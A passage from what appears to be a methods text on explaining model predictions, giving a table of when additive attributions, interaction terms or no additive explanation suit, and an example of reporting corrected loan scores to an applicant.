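|---|---|
| The totals predict the falls within the tolerance, for every size of removal that matters | The totals |
| The totals fail, but the fitted additive explanation passes on new sets | The fitted totals |
| Both fail, but the interactions stay within small groups that people will treat as units | Group totals, after checking that adding each group alone and removing it from the full input have the same effect |
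| Both fail, but a few interaction terms bring the errors on new sets within the tolerance | Single terms plus those interaction terms, refitted together |
| The errors stay too large with as many terms as readers can use | No additive explanation |
| The conclusion changes with the baseline | Totals only for a baseline that matches the question, stated alongside them |

Even without an additive explanation, one can publish the model's outputs for the removals people ask about. A loan applicant, for example, could receive a short list showing the score after correcting each factor alone and after correcting each plausible pair together.
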